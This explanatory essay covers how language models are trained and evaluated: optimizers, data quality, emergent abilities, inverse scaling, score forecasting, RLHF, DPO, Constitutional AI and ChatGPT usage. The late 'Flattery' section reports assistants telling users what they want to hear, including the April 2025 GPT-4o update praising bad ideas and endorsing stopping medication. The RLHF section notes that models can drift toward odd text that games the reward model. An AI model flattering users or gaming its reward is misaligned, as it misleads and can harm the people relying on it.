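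An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into adjustments of the parameters. AdamW, the usual choice, sets the size of the adjustment for each parameter separately. Muon, which both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. The adjustment to a matrix is usually strong in a few directions and faint in all the others, so the model learns slowly from the faint ones. Muon evens them out. It does this with repeated matrix multiplications, which have the effect of putting the strength s of every direction through a simple formula. The last two of DeepSeek's ten rounds use

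s → 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

A direction with a strength of 0.5 goes to 0.83 and then to 1.00, while one already at 1 stays there. The extra computation happens only once per batch, and V4's batches hold at least 75 million tokens, so it adds little to the total.

DeepSeek chose Muon because training converges faster and more stably with it, but did not publish how much compute Muon alone saves. Moonshot's 2.5-fold figure includes the effect of a Muon variant that handles each attention head separately.

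Developers also save compute by finding good training settings on small models. A learning rate that suits a small model can ruin a large one, and trying 20 settings at full size would take as much compute as 20 full runs. Rules such as maximal update parameterization keep the best settings for a small model close to the best settings for a large one. If each small trial uses a hundredth of the compute of a full run, all 20 use a fifth of one run. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) studies rules of this kind for large mixtures of experts. The saving depends on how many trials a developer would otherwise have run.

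Wrong settings can waste a whole training run. Magic, an American company that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its first attempts to scale up kept failing in different ways until it fixed its scaling rules, its low-precision arithmetic and many bugs.

### Better text

The filter for GPT-3's web text selected pages that resembled curated collections. Some newer filters, such as the classifier trained for the 2025 collection UltraFineWeb, instead predict which pages would improve a model's performance.

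*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued that such improvements account for much of what researchers had been calling algorithmic progress, but it relied on its author's experience rather than detailed evidence. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of recipes and collections from different years. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, and include each year's network design, optimizer and training settings.

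Loss would not have been a fair measure, because each collection makes a different kind of text easy to predict. Patel and Han instead used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found:

| What improved from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Training text | 12.0 times |
| Model recipe | 3.7 times |

The gains from better recipes and better text were largely independent. Together, a fixed effect for the recipe and one for the text explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so a new recipe helped about as much on old text as on new. If the gains multiply, the combined gain is 44-fold over six years, or a little less than a doubling each year.

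The gain from text probably came from its quality rather than its quantity. By the Chinchilla rule, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is best spent training a model with 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens of text. Even the 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens, more than such a run needs.

These runs used only about a 330,000th of DeepSeek-V3's compute, and Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to large models. Junk text does a lot of harm to a small model because its capacity is limited, while a large model can absorb more mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to read many times over, so a bigger, lower-quality collection may work better.

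The experiment probably also undervalues work on model design. Many recent innovations, including mixtures of experts according to Patel and Han, were meant to make very large runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting the model into memory. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is too small to have these problems. The experiment is also limited by its easy benchmarks, which are weak evidence of ability in programming or long chains of reasoning.

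### Gains that grow with scale

Estimates like these depend heavily on whether an improvement is worth the same at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for Ho's 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, which together explained less than a 10-fold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested would add another factor of less than 10. That leaves at least a 220-fold gain unexplained.

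They found that much of the gap comes from improvements whose benefit grows with compute. Their main example is the change from the LSTM, an older network that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward, to the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target of 3.4, 29 times as much to reach a harder target of 2.5, and about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017. A test on small models alone would have shown only about an 8-fold advantage for the transformer. Other changes gave about the same gain at every scale, including the choice between Adam and a simpler optimizer and the refinements that separate a recent transformer from an early one.

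Ho's team had given this as a reason for caution about their own extrapolation. Their formula attributes any improvement that model size and training text don't explain to the passage of time, but compute was growing over the same years. If the transformer becomes more useful as compute increases, some of what looks like steady progress from new ideas is the transformer helping more at larger scales. The yearly rate may still describe what happened between 2012 and 2023, but it would overstate how fast methods improve when compute stays fixed.

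Small experiments can also overstate gains, because some gains shrink with scale. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for large ones, and that it could remove some features found in most language models without harm. In much larger tests of its own recipe, one model matched V4-Pro's base model in predicting private code and recent research papers, with about a fiftieth of the compute. A run ten times larger beat every open base model Magic tested on those texts. Magic credits dozens of changes to the design, optimizer, training objective and data. The comparison favors Magic's model, though, because Magic chose its training text for coding and AI research and gave low priority to subjects such as local news and sport.

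So a gain means little without the compute at which it was measured. Patel and Han's 3.7 for model recipes is probably too low for today's largest runs, and their 12.0 for text may be too high.

How much this distorts the figures AI companies use depends on how they measure. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 method would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company runs the 2026 method on the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 2025 method would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain is 2.5-fold. The first figure includes some benefit from the extra compute.

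Davidson wants to know whether AI systems that did their own research could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, and the second figure is the relevant one for that question. He guesses that companies measure every few months, in which case he expects the two figures to be close, because compute grows little between measurements. The difference becomes large only when someone values a years-old idea at today's scale. He asks companies to publish how their new methods perform on the previous year's budget, which would show how large the difference is.

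## Does a lower prediction error bring new abilities?

Loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, but it is an average over all kinds of text, and people use models for particular tasks. Scores on some tasks rise steadily with scale. Scores on others stay at the level of guessing through several tenfold increases in compute and then climb quickly, and on a few tasks larger models do worse. So a developer can forecast the loss of an expensive training run with some confidence and still not know what the model will be able to do.

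### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases of abilities that appear suddenly as models grow in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from small models.

One of their curves shows scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The small GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and scores jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, the exam with four options per question, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

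OpenAI's researchers had suspected that GPT-3 failed the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences because it reads only from left to right. Chinchilla failed it too. But Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's training compute. PaLM also reads only from left to right, so that limitation does not by itself prevent a model from beating chance.

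The size at which an ability appears depends on more than the task. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters did not. Wei and colleagues thought the likely reasons were better training text and changes in design.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Arithmetic tests usually give a point only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets an answer of L digits right with probability

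p^L

For a ten-digit answer:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Loss per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from the first row to the second removes three wrong digits and adds 11 points to the score, while going from the second to the third removes only two more but adds about 80 points. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that gets 0.1 percent of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten and appear to have no ability.

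To test the idea, the team took GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems and rescored them by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer. Scores then improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When the team generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the all-or-nothing rule.

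Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. A model gets the point if it gives the right option the highest probability, so with two options a shift from 49 to 51 percent raises the score on that question from 0 to 1. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-bench appeared under this rule or exact matching. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, those jumps disappeared as well. They also produced jumps in image classifiers that improved smoothly with size, by giving credit only when a classifier got several images in a row right.

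The formula p^L is only approximate, because errors on different digits are not independent. GPT-3 got 80 percent of three-digit additions right, or about 95 percent per digit for a four-digit answer. At that rate it would have got about three quarters of four-digit additions right, but it got only a quarter. The formula explains why the scoring rule makes a change look sharper, but it doesn't give the exact curve.

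Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even in models whose scores were flat. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because they could not use it to predict the scale at which a score would start to rise.

The all-or-nothing score often matters most to users. Someone paying an invoice can't use a total with nine correct digits out of ten, and a program with one wrong character may not run. The jump in usefulness is therefore real even if the model's probability of getting each digit or character right rose gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best measure depends on what people want and did not claim that every emergent ability is an artifact of the measure.

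Their argument has a practical use, because the smooth quantity can help predict the jump. Suppose the loss per digit starts at 0.69 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, would get 0.1, 3, 18 and 42 percent of ten-digit answers right. The first two scores look like failure, but the next two could already be predicted from the trend in loss per digit.

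### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Some jumps in test scores remain after the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same text, tokenizer and architecture. On 12 tests, models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size.

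On eight of the tests, including TriviaQA and RACE, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam test), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). On these, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the Brier score and the probability each model gave to the correct option, and the threshold stayed in about the same place. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved somewhat before the threshold, but a model can improve it without gaining any knowledge, just by becoming less confident. A model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this team's text and tokenizer.

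Whether a jump appears can also depend on the seed, a number that determines a model's random starting parameters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of seeds. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they may see a sudden jump or a steady rise depending on the seed.

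The two groups did not come from the scoring rule, since they still appeared when the team measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. Size also mattered, because no run succeeded until the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. The models had to be well above that minimum before most runs succeeded.

Training full language models hundreds of times was too expensive for Zhao and colleagues. Instead, they took the smallest version of the open model Qwen2.5, which has 500 million parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did 80 runs for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because the models did not answer in the required multiple-choice form. With 10 percent, some runs still failed, while others scored at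 least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, every run scored about 25 percent or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level in every run with only 10 percent MMLU questions. Much of the jump on MMLU may therefore come from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is a much smaller achievement than learning 57 subjects. However, retraining a model with two randomized layers is only a rough stand-in for training one from scratch.

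*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that the training step at which an ability appears is also random in Pythia, a family of open language models. Overwriting the activity of a few attention heads in a partly trained model could also bring out an ability early. At least some apparently new abilities may therefore depend on a small part of the network forming.

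### Small steps under a smooth curve

If single abilities arrive abruptly, the smoothness of the loss needs explaining. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens through training. The loss on a given token typically stayed high, dropped within a fairly short stretch of training, and then stayed low. They fitted each path with an S-shaped curve:

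ℓ(a) = ℓ_end + Δ × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−λ(a − τ)))]

Here, a is the point reached in training, τ is the moment when the token is half learned, Δ is the size of the drop in loss, and λ sets how sharp the drop is. If ℓ_end is 0.5 and Δ is 4, the loss on the token starts near 4.5, passes 2.5 at τ and ends near 0.5.

The drops had much the same shape for all tokens but came at very different times. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and the number learned at each stage roughly followed a power law. Adding up the drops reproduced the smooth decline of the average loss. This held in more than 110 runs on real text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. When the team gave more weight to passages whose tokens the model was about to learn, the loss fell 11 percent faster.

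Models trained in independent runs learned the same token at about the same time, whereas luck played a role in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The first result comes from tracking the prediction of ordinary text, while Zhao and colleagues tested a skill at the edge of what a small model could learn. Luck may matter more for skills of that kind.

An average over tokens can also hide an important change. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to almost zero. The average loss falls by only about 0.0005, too little to notice on a chart, but a user who needs that skill would find the model much more useful.

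### When larger models do worse

The link between loss and ability can also run backwards. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. People found the tasks easy, agreeing with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time. McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

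| Proposed cause | Example | How larger models went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the prompt | Repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling | They corrected the spelling |
| The model imitates bad patterns in its training text | Conclude that P is false from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | They rejected the valid conclusion |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Answer a question to which someone has added "not" | They answered the question without the "not" |
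| The examples in the prompt mislead | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet won | They judged by the result |

The first cause follows from the training objective. A model trained mostly on correct English learns to predict "priors" where a sentence has "prios". A model with a lower loss gives "priors" a higher probability, so it is worse at copying the error.

Some of these trends reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance fell throughout on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. They guessed that a small model can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it, a medium-sized model learns the easier one and answers that instead,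 and a large model can tell them apart. They did not test this directly, and on several tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest. One worked example in the prompt stopped the decline on the four remaining tasks.

Smaller models still sometimes beat larger ones in 2026, but only in a small minority of cases. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems on which models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion. The small models averaged 66 percent and the large ones 42 percent. The researchers picked these problems because they showed a gap, so their 7.7 percent share of the total is more informative than the size of the gap. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, finds that the smaller model won 375 of 10,434 comparisons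 between two models of the same family. In one notable case, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 62.4 percent on a visual test, while a model with 4 billion scored 66.4 percent. The larger model is a mixture of experts with only about 3 billion active parameters, so it was not larger by the measure that matters for compute.

Forecasting shows a more persistent reversal, which continues in the most capable models tested. According to *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), the outputs of more capable models score better on the Brier score, but the same outputs score worse on another smooth measure, the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole predicted range of outcomes with what happened. The proposed cause is that stronger models commit too firmly to their predictions. Choosing a smooth score, as Schaeffer and colleagues advised, therefore doesn't settle whether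 a model has improved, since two reasonable smooth scores can give opposite results.

### Forecasting scores from loss

Researchers have tried to predict a model's task scores by predicting its loss and converting that into a score. The conversion works best when nothing but scale changes. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable trends. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, fell, or changed direction.

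The relation between loss and test scores also depends on how the experiment is set up. The team compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, which tests models with questions about a passage, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when they measured it on computer code. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's. Some apparent failures to find a trend were probably due to limited data. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

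These results are compatible with Du and colleagues' findings, because that team trained all its models on the same text. A developer can use loss to judge which of two network designs will do better on tasks if both train on the same data, but loss is a poor guide to which of two collections of text to use.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to predict a model's task scores. The common method fits a separate S-shaped (logistic) curve from average loss to score for each task. The network instead takes in the model's scores so far and its probabilities on 256,000 separate tokens, which keeps detail that averaging loses. Hu, Pan and colleagues trained it on the records of 144 training runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicted the scores for the rest.

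| | Logistic curves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on 66 tasks, in percentage points | 3.56 | 1.99 |
| How often it ranked two training set-ups correctly | about 64% | 76.6% |

The logistic curves had an advantage in this comparison because they received the true future loss, so the network's gain over them is probably real. The curves' errors were also about four times as large on unfamiliar models as on new runs of familiar ones. But the network's error varied widely between tasks. It was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely next event in a story, and 5.3 points on BoolQ. The network ranked two set-ups correctly 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so many of its choices would still be wrong. It also needs the first fifth of a run before it can forecast anything, and by then the developer has already spent a fifth of the money.

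Forecasting from small runs is also difficult because small models are much more sensitive to their training settings than large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. They saw no law when they tried only 4 or 16 settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, small errors in the fit compound as the prediction moves further from the data. They recommend using small models mainly to learn how a design behaves as it grows, such as whether it improves or worsens relative to a rival design.

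### Before the run and after it

Most people never use a base model, so a developer also has to allow for post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked at about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, most of them post-trained. For each test they estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times what GPT-3 took, the estimates were:

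| Test | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (hard BIG-bench tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% |
| MATH, level 5 (the hardest competition problems) | 54% |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

To test whether such estimates last, the team fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models scoring below the estimated attainable score stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On mathematics, the score attainable with the same compute kept rising, so older estimates were too low. Base models were less predictable, and one with more compute often scored lower than one with less. Base models were already close to the attainable score on knowledge tests, but fell well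 short of it on mathematics and following instructions.

Before a training run, a developer can predict the loss fairly well if the design and text are familiar, and can roughly estimate a ceiling for scores on established tests. If a test gives points only for complete answers, smaller models' loss on those answers may show whether scores are about to rise. These methods are little help in predicting results on a task where every earlier model is still guessing, or in mathematics after the next change in post-training.

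*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, warns that an ability can appear after a small increase in scale or training time, so tests on smaller or partly trained models offer limited assurance about the final model. Developers therefore have to test for dangerous abilities once pretraining ends and again after post-training, which can bring out abilities that the base model rarely shows.

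## How is a text predictor turned into a chatbot?

A base model continues text, and a likely continuation isn't always an answer. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", the model may write "Paris", or it may write "What is the capital of Spain?", because many web pages that contain the first question are quizzes. Pre-training favors the likelier continuation, regardless of what the person wanted. Users of GPT-3 got around this by putting worked examples in the prompt, which took some skill.

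OpenAI's longer-lasting remedy was to train the model further on answers people liked, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method came from earlier work on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 models of three sizes and called the results InstructGPT.

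### The InstructGPT recipe

| Stage | Prompts | What people supplied | What the stage produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 13,000 | A good answer to each prompt | A model that imitates the answers |
| Reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt | A second model that scores answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing | InstructGPT |

About 40 contractors wrote and ranked the answers. They also wrote the earliest prompts, because GPT-3's customers rarely typed plain instructions. Most later prompts came from customers who tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Nearly half of these were requests to write something, such as a story. Over 96 percent of the data was in English.

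The first stage is ordinary next-token training on the contractors' answers. OpenAI went through the examples 16 times. The loss on held-out examples started to rise after the first pass, but people still preferred the output of models trained for longer. Loss was therefore a poor measure of quality at this stage, although it had worked well in pre-training.

Ranking answers is less work than writing them, so the second stage gets more judgments from the same people. Four ranked answers contain 6 pairs, and nine contain 36. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and gives a single number, r. For each pair, with r_w for the answer people preferred and r_l for the other, its loss is

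loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a probability of 82 percent and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.70. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected answers.

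The reward model had 6 billion parameters, because training a 175-billion-parameter version was sometimes unstable. It correctly predicted 72 percent of the choices made by the contractors whose rankings it was trained on, and 70 percent of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time, so the model could hardly have scored much higher.

In the last stage, the model from the first stage writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, though. If training raises its score without restraint, the model drifts toward odd text that scores well and that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. Training maximizes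 the average of

r(x, y) − β ln[P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] + γ ln P(t)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, P is the probability the model now gives to a text, and P₀ is the probability the first-stage model gave it. If an answer has become 20 times as likely, the logarithm is 3.0. With β at 0.1 (a made-up value), the penalty is 0.3, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than 0.3.

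The last term mixes ordinary pre-training into the new training, using t, a passage from GPT-3's pre-training text. Without this term, the tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation. Adding it removed most of that loss and hardly affected how much people liked the answers.

### What the result says about scale

The contractors preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Both had read 300 billion tokens, so the small model's pre-training had taken less than a hundredth of the compute. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won by much more:

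| Rival, also with 175 billion parameters | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% |

FLAN and T0 are collections of standard language tests rewritten as instructions. OpenAI trained models on about a million examples from each, a form of instruction tuning. These models did worse than one trained on a far smaller set of examples and rankings, probably because FLAN and T0 consist largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests.

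Tuning also took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for the largest model at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, under 2 percent of what GPT-3's pre-training took. In 2022, a developer whose model ignored instructions could therefore gain far more from a little post-training than from pre-training with a hundred times the compute.

The raters' preference doesn't show that the small model had as much knowledge as the large one. Raters were comparing answers to everyday requests, most of them for writing or ideas, and GPT-3 often failed because its output didn't address the task at all. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger tuned models did better than their GPT-3 counterparts. Raters also preferred the answers of the largest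 tuned model to those of the smaller ones. Much of the effect of post-training came from bringing out abilities the models had already gained in pre-training, and larger models gain more of them.

The model's behavior also depends on what its raters consider a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Contractors who had contributed no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, but they were hired through the same companies. During training, the team told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user, but in the final evaluation it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness.

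### How the recipe has changed

Reinforcement learning with PPO is awkward to run. It needs the model being trained, a frozen copy for the penalty, the reward model and a fourth network that predicts rewards, and the model has to write new answers throughout. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed how to drop most of this. For any reward r, the model that best balances reward against drift has a known form:

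P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

So the model's own probabilities already define a reward. Z is impossible to compute in practice, because it adds up over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt. It cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss leaves

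loss = −ln σ(β ln[P(y_w | x) / P₀(y_w | x)] − β ln[P(y_l | x) / P₀(y_l | x)])

A developer can minimize this loss by ordinary training on pairs of answers that people have ranked, with no reward model and no new answers to generate. But the model learns only from answers collected beforehand, which may look less and less like its own as training goes on. To address this, Meta repeated the process over six rounds for Llama 3, collecting new comparisons from the latest models each time. It found that the method took less compute than PPO and produced models that followed instructions better.

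Another change was to replace some of the human judges with a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles and had a model use them to criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests. They trained the model on the rewritten answers. Then they had a model pick the better of two answers according to a principle, and trained a reward model on those choices. People still judged helpfulness. Written principles take less human work to produce than thousands of rankings and are easier for outsiders to inspect, but the model's own flaws affect how it applies them.

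Anthropic's principles have since grown into a long document. The version it published in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for the behavior it wants instead of listing rules. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers. Developers now also use much of their post-training compute for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

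### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT. The main difference was in the worked examples, for which people wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The chatbot still predicts text. The software joins the conversation so far into one passage, with special tokens to show who wrote what, and the model continues it with the assistant's next message. When the model produces the token that marks the end of a message, the software stops and waits for the user.

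| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | over 800 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The 2023 and October 2025 figures come from a speech by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Willison (2025) reported live in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. The other two 2025 figures come from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*, and the February 2026 figure comes from CTV News. The last figure comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), which counts the company's "collective" weekly users and so may include people who use only its other products. The difference is probably small, since Sacra, an investment research firm, quotes an OpenAI manager who gave a figure of 1.2 billion for ChatGPT alone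 on November 2. All of these figures are OpenAI's own counts.

The most detailed evidence on what people do with ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, who include OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. It follows the product from its launch to July 2025, when about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it. Early users were mostly men, but the gender gap had narrowed dramatically, and use was growing faster in poorer countries. To protect privacy, the researchers had software classify the messages. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the study's sample at 1.5 million conversations.

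More than 70 percent of use was unrelated to work. About 49 percent of messages asked for information or advice, and fewer asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or a plan. Nearly 80 percent of conversations were for practical guidance, looking things up or writing. Even for writing, people more often gave ChatGPT their own text to edit or translate than asked for a new one. Programming made up only 4 percent of messages, and companionship and personal reflection about 2 percent. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the picture was "more wholesome and practical than I expected."

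InstructGPT's customers mainly asked for new text, and only 12 percent of their prompts were open questions. They were developers and enthusiasts trying out a model, so the difference mostly reflects a change in audience. The ChatGPT study leaves out business accounts and programmers who reach the models through other software, so it understates use at work. Its data end in mid-2025, before many of the features people now use were available. When ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users in 2026, OpenAI reported that use of its search feature had nearly tripled in a year.

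### Flattery

Training on human approval also teaches a model to please people in ways that don't help them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five leading assistants all tended to tell users what they seemed to want to hear. Part of the cause was the comparison data, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's stated views. Both people and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

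OpenAI ran into this on a large scale after it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and endorsing decisions such as stopping medication, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

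OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem, and none of them checked for flattery. The automatic test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

User ratings are an unreliable safeguard because people enjoy being agreed with. In a 2025 study led by Myra Cheng at Stanford, 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did, including when the user described deceiving someone. Volunteers then discussed personal conflicts with either a flattering or a neutral model. Those who talked to the flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so a developer who trains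 a model on such ratings will reinforce the flattery.

### Confident guessing

Language models also produce confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. On tasks that relied only on a text in the prompt, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But assistants still make up facts when they answer from what they learned in training.

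*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, starts its explanation with pre-training. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out if it has seen them only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper argues, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

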